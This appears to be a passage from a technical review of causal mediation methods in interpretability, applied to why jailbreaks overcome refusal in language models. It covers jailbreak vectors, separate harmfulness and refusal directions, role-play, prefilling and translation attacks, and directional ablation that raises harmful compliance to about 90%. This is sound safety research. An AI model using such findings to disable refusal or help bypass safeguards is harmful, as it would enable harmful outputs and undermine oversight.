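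### Mediation analysis of gender bias

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). In one experiment, they gave GPT-2 models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio from about 0.14 to 13.1. To find the indirect effects, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set neurons to the values those neurons had taken when the prompt said "man". In a second experiment, they changed a pronoun and used attention heads as the mediators.

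They found that a few heads accounted for much of the effect. In GPT-2 Small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The heads also worked fairly independently, since their separate indirect effects summed to within about 11% of their joint effect in every model.

For neurons, however, the separate effects in GPT-2 Small added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify each other's effects. But some of the gap may come from measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio. If three neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1 on its own, but together they multiply the ratio by 8, an effect of 7.

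For the attention heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues found this surprising in such a non-linear model, and showed that it follows if there is no interaction. They checked for interaction by comparing each head's pure and total indirect effects on each example, and the two were close.

### Every component has a bypass

Later researchers often measured only one of the two indirect effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (June 2026) showed how misleading this can be in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They consider a single component of the model, such as an attention head. Let h be the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, and r the sum of everything else in the stream there. The rest of the model takes r + h as input. Patching the head replaces h but leaves r unchanged, so the residual connection guarantees a route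 around every head and every MLP.

This addition doesn't create an interaction by itself. An interaction arises when later layers respond non-linearly to the sum. As a simple case, suppose the output is the square of r + h, and both start at zero. If the new prompt changes h by 1 and r by 2, the interaction is 3² − 1² − 2² + 0² = 4. This is the product of the two changes, 1 × 2, and the second derivative of the square, which is 2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version:

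interaction = δₕᵀ H̄ δᵣ

Here δₕ and δᵣ are the changes in h and r, and H̄ contains the second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if changing the prompt has no effect on either the head or its bypass, whichever one it is. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes are additive, for instance because the later layers are linear throughout that region.

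The most common form of patching copies a value from the comparison prompt into the original run, and so measures the total indirect effect. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the natural indirect effect, the name Pearl gave to the pure one.) They ranked all the attention heads in a model by each effect and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical:

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
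|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | One word | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| Naming who receives an object | Names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Naming who receives an object | Names replaced | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| Naming who receives an object | Names replaced | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Predicting a later year | Different starting year | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| Predicting a later year | Different starting year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

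The rankings agreed when the prompts were very similar, which may explain why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction after changing one pronoun. None of these tasks involved jailbreaks, but a jailbreak often surrounds the request with a lot of new text. This can change both the feature and its bypass considerably, so a large interaction would not be surprising.

Results from artificial models are a poor guide to interaction in trained language models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined 129 small transformers that other researchers had compiled from programs, and 99 of them had essentially no interaction. The compiler stores each variable in its own perpendicular subspace, and each operation uses only the variables it needs, but a trained language model need not be organized this way.

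In GPT-2 Small, individual heads show what the low correlations mean. For the task of naming who receives an object, the table gives each head's contribution to the difference between the scores (logits) of the right and wrong names:

| Head | Usual role | Pure indirect | Interaction | Total indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
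| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |

L9H9 has the largest pure indirect effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest total effect. L9H6 seems to help by one measure and harm by the other. L5H5 has almost no pure indirect effect because the heads that would use its output need a repeated name, and the comparison prompt contains none. Similarly, a feature of a jailbreak might have no effect in a plain request but be essential when the rest of the jailbreak is present.

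Using more similar prompts would reduce the interaction, but it could also hide part of the mechanism. When the researchers swapped only the names, so that both prompts contained a repeated name, L5H5 fell from second to outside the top 26 in total indirect effect.

### Self-repair

A component can also seem unimportant because other parts of the model compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that tested factual knowledge. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer.

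When McGrath and colleagues removed an important layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributed 1.0 would lower the score by only about 0.3. They ruled out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, as the explanation because their model was trained without it.

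Self-repair can hide a real cause, as the backup gene complex does. If a backup takes over when a feature stays at its plain value, copying that value into the jailbreak run will barely reduce compliance, even though the feature caused the compliance in the unedited run.

Testing features one at a time can underestimate their importance. On the task of predicting a later year, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing one MLP from GPT-2 Small lowered the score by 0.37, and removing only the next one lowered it by 0.52. Removing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the two separate drops combined (0.89), because each MLP had partly compensated for the loss of the other.

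Editing the plain run as well is a quick check. If the feature alone is enough to produce compliance, copying its jailbreak value into the plain run will reveal an effect that the backup hid. But if the feature works only together with the rest of the jailbreak, and a backup also exists, both edits can show no effect. The researcher would then have to set the feature to its plain value while holding the backup at its value from the unedited jailbreak run. Holding every later component fixed would not work, because an early feature can affect the answer only by changing some of them. Even holding only the backup fixed may create a combination of values that no prompt would produce, which risks activating a hidden pathway.

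This test requires knowing where the backup is. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and far more groups of three or more. A negative interaction is only a rough clue to which heads are backups. Four known backup heads behave like the heads that copy the right name, and all four have negative interactions. Yet when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the main copying heads, three of these four had about the same effect as before. Another backup head had a much smaller interaction, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Researchers first found the backup heads by removing whole groups of heads at once, guided by hypotheses about what each group did.

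## Mediation of real jailbreaks: what the experiments found

If a successful jailbreak leaves a feature at the value it had under the plain request, then M(1) = M(0) and no effect passes through that feature. Observation can therefore rule out a feature as a mediator, but to show that a feature is one, a researcher has to undo the jailbreak's change to it and see whether refusals return.

The simplest hypothesis is that all jailbreaks share a single mediator. On this view, every successful jailbreak weakens the same internal signal of harmfulness or refusal, and the model complies because that signal is too weak.

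### The case for a single mediator

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a shared mechanism in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they averaged the difference between the activations with and without the jailbreak, at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer. They call the result a jailbreak vector. They subtracted these vectors while the models processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, and added them while the models processed plain requests. The ranges in the table cover the vectors for different jailbreak types:

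| Model | Still successful after subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting a random vector | Compliance after adding a jailbreak vector to plain requests | After adding a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 66% | 34–83% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 57% | 43–89% | 19% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 61% | 27–93% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 71% | 41–69% | 19% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak also stopped jailbreaks of very different types, including meaningless strings found by automated search. This is good evidence that the vectors share a component that is causally relevant to compliance. Jailbreaks are easy to disrupt, since even random vectors stopped 29% to 43% of the attacks, sometimes only because the model's answer broke off.

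The shared component need not represent harmfulness, since a jailbreak vector includes everything that the added text changes. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) reports that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request can reduce refusal. The shared component could therefore partly represent the presence of extra instructions. Vectors made from harmless additions of similar length would have been a useful control.

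Ball and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions. Most successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the instruction less similar to this direction, though the drop in similarity was much smaller in MPT 7B. The researchers did not test whether reversing the drop would restore refusal, and they describe this part of their study as correlational.

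The size of the fall also didn't match the success rates. An attack that places the request among creative-writing tasks caused one of the largest falls but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen, an attack with a villainous persona caused a smaller fall and succeeded 97% of the time. This mismatch counts against the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, because compliance might only require the signal to drop below some threshold.

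### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

There was already evidence that jailbreaks can succeed without hiding the harm from the model. Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that the model still accurately represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, according to *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026). Ball and colleagues point out that this analysis covered only two jailbreaks.

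Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether the two signals are the same. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. They were interested in the cases where harmfulness and refusal disagree:

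| Instruction | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complied | Close to refused harmful instructions | Close to accepted harmless ones |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Close to accepted harmless instructions | Close to refused harmful ones |

The first position seems to reflect harmfulness and the second refusal. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, and steering harmless requests along either direction made models refuse them.

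Zhao and colleagues then tried to separate the harmfulness and refusal directions causally. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". They conclude that refusal steering doesn't reverse the model's judgement of harm.

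The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but the conclusion about judgement is less certain. For harmful requests, refusal steering changed "Certainly" to "No", so it may make the word "No" more likely regardless of what the model has computed about harm. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may cause refusal in a shallow way, by eliciting words that express refusal.

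Their evidence about jailbreaks is observational. Jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal often stayed high. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. This is evidence against the harmfulness signal being the only mediator, but the refusal signal could still be a mediator.

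Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found attacks that don't fit either version. They measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the prompt, for successful jailbreaks of three kinds:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low |
| Rewording of the request | Low | High |
| Disguise as computer code | Low | Low |

If a persona attack leaves the harmfulness signal high, a fall in that signal can't mediate the attack's effect. Likewise, a fall in the refusal signal can't mediate the effect of rewording if rewording leaves that signal high. This argument covers only the signals as Chua and colleagues measured them. A third signal, or the same signals at other positions, could still mediate the effects of all three attacks.

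Chua and colleagues also trained models to activate the two directions together, which cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama by a factor of 4.67. The training is useful as a defence, but the result doesn't identify a mediator, because the training also taught the model directly to write refusals.

### Undoing what role-play changes

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, combined observation with intervention. They wrote four role-play prompts, each with a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested them on four models. They matched every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They then measured how strongly each model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones by taking the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

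When role-play overturned a refusal, the difference between the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests kept 75% to 80% of its original strength at the request itself, but only 9% to 14% at the tokens that introduce the answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, 26% to 30% remained at those tokens. These figures are averages for late layers in three models, measured along the direction the difference had without role-play.

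In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues also replaced the outputs of selected attention heads at the tokens that introduce the answer. They copied outputs from a prompt without the scenario into the same prompt with it, and then did the reverse. They tested the closing instructions in the same way. The first kind of copying measures the total indirect effect through the heads and the second the pure one, so the difference between them is the interaction. All figures are percentage points of harmful compliance on held-out requests:

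| Part of the role-play | Total indirect effect | Pure indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, through three heads | 56.2 | 20.5 | 35.7 |
| Closing instructions, through three other heads | 29.5 | 1.2 | 28.3 |

Random groups of the same number of heads did not reproduce the reductions in compliance. The selected heads therefore mediate part of the effect of these prompts, but mostly in combination with other changes, and for the closing instructions almost the whole effect is due to interaction.

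Chowdhury and colleagues say that these results establish causal influence but do not show that the weakened distinction between harmful and harmless requests mediates it. They edited the heads without testing whether the heads affect refusal through that distinction.

### When a restored refusal is weak evidence

An edit to a model's activations can restore refusal without undoing the change the jailbreak made. When Chowdhury and colleagues steered activations towards their average without the scenario, refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so much of the effect may have been a general push towards refusing.

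*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studies an attack that supplies the beginning of the model's answer, so that the model continues it. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Kwon replaced the activation where the answer begins with the average activation for harmful prompts, and refusal returned to 100%. Kwon also ran a control that other studies would benefit from, using the average for harmless prompts instead, and refusal again returned to 100%. Any such replacement disrupted the attack, and the model then fell back on refusing.

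Adding only the harmfulness direction restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same length. But some random directions restored refusal in up to 60% of cases, so comparing with just one of them could have been misleading.

A narrow patch that fails to restore refusal is weak evidence against mediation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, studied a model instructed to withhold the answer to a two-option question. Patching one token position from a run without that instruction always made the model give the answer. The reverse patch never produced an explicit refusal when applied at one position, but did so 84% of the time when applied at three.

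### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja propose replacing the search for a global explanation of all jailbreaks with local explanations of why a particular jailbreak worked on a particular request. Their method, LOCA, starts from a request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that succeeded. It looks for a small set of changes to the activations in one layer that makes the model refuse the jailbreak version too.

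LOCA takes its candidate directions from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = φ(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Most entries of f are zero, and each nonzero entry gives the strength of one direction in W_d. The sum ĥ should be close to h. Researchers label a direction by examining the texts for which its entry in f is high, such as harmful requests or computer code.

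The method then works as follows:

1. Match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the plain request. Since the jailbreak is usually longer, LOCA repeats tokens of the plain request until the lengths agree. The fixed tokens after the instruction match one to one.
2. For every token and every direction v, estimate how much patching along v would help. The aim is to reduce the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities for the first token of the answer are from those for the plain request.
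3. Make the most promising patch, and recalculate all the estimates with that patch in place.
4. Repeat, up to 20 times.

The estimate in step 2 is a product of two numbers:

(g·v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak)·v)

Here g is the gradient of the divergence with respect to the jailbreak's activation. If the divergence falls by 0.5 for each unit along v, and the plain request's projection onto v is 1.2 higher than the jailbreak's, the estimated fall is 0.6.

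Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from the dataset of Kirch and colleagues. The headline figure of six changes comes from Llama, and the other models needed more:

| Model | Eligible pairs | Average number of changes | Layers patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | 6 to 8 | Early |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438 | about 9 | 36 onwards |
| Qwen-3-8B | 222 | about 10 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | about 12 | 10 |

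A pair that had not returned to refusal after 20 changes counted as 20, so the true average is higher wherever this happened. Kumar and Ahuja tested only some of the Gemma-3 pairs.

Two earlier methods generally failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja had adapted them from a somewhat different task, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they do what they were designed for. Both methods average their gradients over tokens and choose all the changes at once. In Gemma-2, removing either LOCA's token-by-token estimates or its recalculation after each patch made it perform worse. The benefit of recalculating suggests that how much a change helps depends on which others are already in place.

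"Refusal" in these results means that the most likely first token of the answer is the same as for the plain request. This criterion fails if a refusal and a harmful answer begin with the same word, such as "I", which happened in 10% of eligible Llama pairs and 5.5% of Gemma-2 pairs, counting training and test data together. An answer can also begin like a refusal and then comply, as in Kazei's experiment. Kumar and Ahuja had a grader judge complete answers for 50 Llama pairs, and LOCA again did better than the earlier methods. But the grader judged only answers produced after all 20 changes, so there is less evidence that six are enough to prevent a harmful answer.

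### Is the set that LOCA finds the mediator?

LOCA sets some projections in the jailbreak run to their values from the plain run. This edit measures a total indirect effect, here for one request. If the patches change nothing else of importance and the model really refuses, the patched projections together carry an effect of that jailbreak and so count as a mediator, though not necessarily the only one.

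One reason is that other sets might work equally well. Suppose a jailbreak lowers ten features that each contribute 1 to a refusal score, so that the score falls from 10 to 0, and the model refuses whenever the score is at least 6. Restoring any six features brings back refusal, and there are 210 ways to choose six. LOCA would return one of these sets, although all ten features contributed equally. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found several refusal directions that work independently of each other, so real models may well have such alternatives.

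LOCA's results support the same conclusion. Kumar and Ahuja examined a jailbreak that told Llama it was in a special developer mode. In layer 11, LOCA restored refusal with two changes, strengthening a direction associated with harmful requests and weakening one associated with requests for code. In layer 3, it needed five changes, involving directions associated with generic text, website cookies and newsletters, chemical companies (twice) and harmless questions. The last change strengthened the direction for harmless questions, which one would expect to make refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted this direction.

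The two sets are compatible, because the changes in layer 3 could cause those in layer 11. But someone who saw only the second set could not have guessed the interpretation of the first, that the jailbreak hid the harm and made the request resemble a coding task. In addition, the labels describe when an entry of f is high, whereas LOCA patches the projection onto the corresponding direction in W_d. Since dictionary directions overlap, that projection can change while the labelled entry stays at zero.

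The search is another reason for caution. Llama's dictionary has more than 125,000 directions, and the jailbreak in the case study has several hundred tokens, so each step chooses among tens of millions of possible patches by their estimated effect on the outcome. Kumar and Ahuja report no comparison with a dictionary of random directions. If LOCA needed about as many changes with random directions, the labels would explain little. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set of changes, since it never checks whether later changes have made earlier ones unnecessary.

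A more basic problem with token matching is that a feature at the 300th token of a jailbreak has no value M(0) if the plain request has only 15 tokens, so the matching rule has to supply one. Kumar and Ahuja found that LOCA worked about as well on Llama when they matched the instruction tokens at random.

This is partly reassuring because the results don't depend on an arbitrary choice, but it weakens explanations that refer to particular tokens. If a value from almost any token of the plain request works, the patch may be inserting a general signal that the request should be refused, instead of restoring what the jailbreak changed at that token. Kumar and Ahuja similarly suggest that most tokens of the refused request share a "safety" subspace. Kwon's control would help here, because if values from a harmless prompt also restored refusal, the patches would be working by disruption. The problem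 is smaller in the middle layers of Llama, where LOCA mostly patches the fixed tokens after the instruction, which have real counterparts in the plain request.

LOCA also does not measure the pure indirect effect. The heads that Chowdhury and colleagues tested show how much this effect can differ from the total indirect effect.

### Local explanations and a shared mediator

Local explanations could differ from one jailbreak to the next even if all jailbreaks shared a mediator. A persona and a request disguised as code might change different features in early layers, and each of these might then reduce the same refusal signal in later layers. The poor transfer of Kirch and colleagues' probes to new attacks is equally consistent with this arrangement and with entirely separate mechanisms.

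Kumar and Ahuja interpret the directions LOCA selected for only one jailbreak. Reporting them for hundreds of jailbreaks would show whether the same directions recur. A more direct test would be to patch LOCA's early changes into the jailbreak run while holding the later refusal signal at its jailbreak value. If refusal no longer returned, the early changes would work through that signal, whereas if it still returned, they would have another route.

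## Stability, specificity and uniqueness: how much a causal claim says

If one patch restores refusal on one jailbreak, the patched feature is causally relevant to compliance in Woodward's minimal sense. A developer who wants to base a defence on that feature also needs to know whether the effect holds for other requests and attacks, whether the feature changes other behaviour, and whether another feature would work just as well.

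Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, argues that true causal claims can differ in how informative they are about what an effect depends on. He grades them by several further properties, most of which come in degrees.

### Four ways to grade a causal claim

A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it would still hold if background conditions changed. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a racist society that denies education to people with dark skin, who therefore never learn to read. Dark skin is a cause of illiteracy there, but it would stop being one if the schools admitted everyone.

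A cause can be specific in two senses. In the first, its different settings produce different results, as when each position of a radio's tuning dial brings in a different station. The on–off switch is less specific because it controls only whether there is any sound. In the second sense, a specific cause has few other effects. Smoking is not specific in this sense because it causes many diseases.

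Proportionality concerns the choice of variable. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck at red targets of any shade and at no others. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Woodward accepts that the scarlet colour caused the pecking, because a blue target would not have done so. But "the red colour caused the pecking" is a better explanation, because it implies, as the scarlet claim does not, that the pigeon would also have pecked at a maroon target. Among causal claims that pass the minimal test, Woodward recommends those that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes.

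He settled on this wording after a counterexample from Franklin-Hall (2016), who imagined a colour variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Pecking matches the two values perfectly, yet the variable leaves out every other colour. Directional ablation has a similar limitation, since comparing a projection's usual value with zero does not show what happens at the values that jailbreaks produce.

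Conditional irrelevance explains when a coarse description is good enough. Y is irrelevant to an effect E conditional on X if X and Y each affect E but, once an intervention has fixed X, further changes in Y compatible with that value of X make no difference to E. For example, once we fix a gas's temperature, pressure and volume, the positions and speeds of its molecules make almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour. This fails for some exceptional arrangements of molecules, and Woodward allows weaker versions of the condition that hold for most values or within a large range.

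In a language model, the activation corresponds to the molecules and the feature to the temperature. If fixing the feature made the rest of the activation irrelevant to compliance, one number could replace the activation's 2,048 in explaining whether the model complies. A persona that made the model comply whatever the feature's value would violate this condition. Whether the condition holds also depends on which outcome is being explained. Even if the feature's value determined whether the model complied, the rest of the activation would still affect the words it used.

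Woodward applies his criteria only to explanations that someone can actually produce, so a coarse explanation of an answer can do well on them even if the weights already contain a complete one. It may be possible in principle to derive the behaviour of the stock market from fundamental physics, but an economist can't learn from this what share prices depend on.

Franklin-Hall also objected that proportionality favours lumping unrelated causes together. Suppose that tickling the pigeon's chin or stimulating its brain also makes it peck. One could then define a single variable that is true if the target is red, the pigeon's chin is tickled or its brain is stimulated. Woodward replies that these are three variables, because an experimenter can change each one separately and block its effect on pecking separately. A blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to colour but not to tickling, and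 the combined variable hides this difference.

A non-linear probe for jailbreak success could compute a combined variable of this kind. Its output might be high if a prompt sets up a persona or disguises the request as code. Changing the activations to raise that output might then increase compliance through either route. But a defence that blocked the persona route would leave the code route open, and we could not tell from the probe's output which route a prompt had used.

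### Stability across languages

Arditi and colleagues derived their refusal directions from English prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether such directions also work in 13 other languages. They machine-translated harmful and harmless prompts and derived a direction from 128 of each. They then ablated it while models from four families responded to 572 harmful requests in each language. A classifier judged the answers after translation back into English.

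Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. In the three models tested with these non-English directions, compliance reached roughly 90% or more in every language in which the model had previously refused reliably. Adding a direction reduced compliance to near zero in most languages.

Yoruba was the exception. Without any edit, Gemma-2-9B complied with 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English. Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Yoruba to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance to 28%. The direction therefore affects refusal in Yoruba too, but adding it does not bring refusal up to the level of the other languages. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction transfers only between languages in which the model has learned to refuse, which seems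 too absolute given these results.

These experiments are interventional, and they provide good evidence that the effect of the refusal direction is stable across languages. The explanation that Wang and colleagues offer for jailbreaks by translation rests mostly on observation. They found that refusal directions from different languages were nearly parallel, but that activations for harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two groups form tight, distant clusters:

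| Language | Gemma: separation | Gemma: compliance | Llama: separation | Llama: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.31 | 0.4% | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.29 | 1.4% | 0.22 | 3.5% |
| Chinese | 0.28 | 3.1% | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| Thai | 0.28 | 4.5% | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Yoruba | 0.23 | 56.6% | 0.32 | 82.9% |

In Gemma, compliance rises as separation falls, which is what the explanation predicts. In Llama, Yoruba has the second-best separation but by far the highest compliance, while German has the worst separation but low compliance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba score is misleading because the harmful prompts form a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. If so, the score does not reliably measure what the explanation requires.

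They also ran one intervention related to this explanation, using a vector computed by subtracting the average activation of refused harmful requests from the average for those that had succeeded. Adding this vector made 20% to 70% of refused requests succeed, and subtracting it restored refusal in nearly all the successful ones. Moving activations along this vector therefore affects compliance. But to test whether poor separation causes the failures in Yoruba, one would have to change the separation itself and see whether refusals increased.

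### Stability across attacks

An effect that is stable across languages may not be stable across attacks. The plain requests that Wang and colleagues translated contained no personas or disguises. Other experiments varied the attack, but they provide evidence of different kinds:

| Result | Kind of evidence | What varied | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ablating or adding a refusal direction | Interventional | Language | The effect persists in all 14 languages, with weaker control in Yoruba |
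| Wang and colleagues, comparing directions and clusters | Observational | Language | Directions are similar, but separation differs |
| Ball and colleagues, subtracting a jailbreak vector | Interventional | Type of jailbreak | A vector from one type also stops other types |
| Kirch and colleagues, testing probes on new attacks | Predictive | Attack method | Mean accuracy is below 70% for most models |
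| Chua and colleagues, measuring harmfulness and refusal signals | Observational | Type of attack | Different attacks lower different signals |

The interventional results suggest effects shared across backgrounds, while the evidence for attack-specific features is mainly predictive and observational. These findings are compatible, because a probe can transfer badly even if the feature it detects has the same effect everywhere.

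Suppose that a high feature adds 20 percentage points to compliance under every attack method, from a base of 10%. A detailed persona adds another 40. In method A, the prompts with a high feature also have the persona, whereas in method B the prompts with a low feature have it:

| Method | Compliance with a high feature | Compliance with a low feature | Observed difference | Effect of raising the feature |
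|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | +60 points | +20 points |
| B | 30% | 50% | −20 points | +20 points |

A probe trained on method A would learn that a high value of the feature predicts success. On method B, the probe would do worse than guessing, even though the feature's effect is perfectly stable. Some of Kirch and colleagues' probes also did worse than guessing on new attacks.

A direct test would be to make the same change to the feature in prompts from each attack method and compare the effects. The experiment by Ball and colleagues comes closest, but their vectors were too broad to show which feature has the stable effect.

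### Whether a model refuses and how it refuses

A direction that affects refusal may also affect other aspects of the answer. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied the wording of refusals in Gemma-2-9B. The model refuses harmful requests in terms of safety, for instance by saying that an answer would be dangerous. When users ask for its hidden instructions, it usually refuses by referring to itself as a language model.

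The researchers calculated the difference between the average activations for harmful requests and for ordinary questions, using ten prompts of each kind. They then added this direction in layer 20 while the model processed ten requests for its hidden instructions. A strength of 1 equals the average distance between harmful and ordinary prompts along the direction. They also ran the reverse experiment, adding a direction for questions about the model itself to ten harmful requests. The table gives the number of matching phrases per 100 tokens:

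| Strength | Safety phrases, after adding the harmful-request direction | Self-description phrases, after adding the self-reference direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 3.95 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 7.11 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 9.50 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 10.37 | 2.75 |
| Random direction | 1.13 to 2.16 | 0.22 (at strength 2) |

With the harmful-request direction added, the model still refused more than 80% of the time and its answers stayed coherent. So the direction gave some fine control over the wording but had much less effect on whether the model refused. The researchers also tried three random directions of the same length.

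Ten prompts is a very small sample, but the change in wording was consistent. Before the edit, five of the ten answers contained no safety phrases, and one answer, with a rate of 13.6, accounted for over half of the average. At strength 2, nine of the ten had a rate of at least 9.6. The effect also appeared in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, where the rate rose from 1.72 to 6.37 at strength 1, while random directions gave a rate of 1.35. In that model, only one of the four layers tested gave a large effect without the answers breaking down, and only at strengths up to 1.

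It is less clear that the decision to refuse stayed fixed. The list of safety phrases included "I cannot provide", a standard refusal. In a separate set of 20 such requests, a language model judged 35% of the unedited answers to be deflections instead of formal refusals. The edit may therefore have turned some deflections into firmer refusals as well as changing their vocabulary. Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge that a measure independent of the phrase list would be better.

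They also claim that the self-reference direction had an effect about ten times smaller, but their numbers don't support this. At strength 2, the two rates rose by 7.8 and 2.5 phrases per 100 tokens, a ratio of about three. Proportionally, the self-description phrases increased more, 13-fold compared with 4-fold. The two phrase lists also differ in length and content, so the effects can't be compared on a common scale.

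Another of their experiments shows how a change in wording can be mistaken for compliance. They removed 250 sparse-autoencoder features associated with questions about the model itself. Refusals of such questions fell from 100% to 35%, as measured by a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. But average compliance, which a judge rated from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.55). Most of the responses that no longer counted as refusals were deflections.

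When Khindkar and Povarova instead removed 250 features associated with harmful requests, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.85 (interval 0.30 to 1.50), while compliance with questions about the model itself barely changed. But a similar edit in layer 31 raised compliance by 0.75 on harmful requests and by 0.65 on questions about the model. The specificity of the effect depended on the layer, so any claim about it must include the layer.

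Khindkar and Povarova also describe work by Joad and colleagues (2026), who derived separate directions for eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The directions pointed different ways, but steering along any of them was about equally effective at producing refusals. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal, which a language model judged on harmful requests that Gemma and Llama already refused. Joad and colleagues also found that the categories shared a core of sparse-autoencoder features, while other features were specific to a category or style.

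The eleven directions resemble shades of red in the pigeon example. If each produces refusal because of the part they share, that part is the more proportional cause of refusal. Given the shared part, the rest of each direction would not affect whether the model refuses, but would still affect the wording. To test this, researchers could remove the shared part from each direction and steer with the remainder. If the model no longer refused harmless requests but still changed its style, the shared part would explain the refusals.

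### Sufficient, necessary and sole causes

Researchers often show that a component affects a behaviour and then call it "the mechanism" of that behaviour. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three claims that this wording conflates. A component is sufficient, in their sense, if intervening on it shifts the model's behaviour on average. It is necessary for a particular prompt if the behaviour would not have occurred without it. It is the only mechanism if no other route could produce the behaviour. Patching experiments usually establish only sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues recommend also testing the effect of disrupting the component, but this doesn't establish that it is the only mechanism either.

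A simple model shows why. Suppose that two features, a and b, contribute to a refusal score and the model refuses if a + b is at least 6:

| Request and edit | a | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no edit | 5 | 5 | Refuses |
| Harmful, a removed | 0 | 5 | Complies |
| Harmful, b removed | 5 | 0 | Complies |
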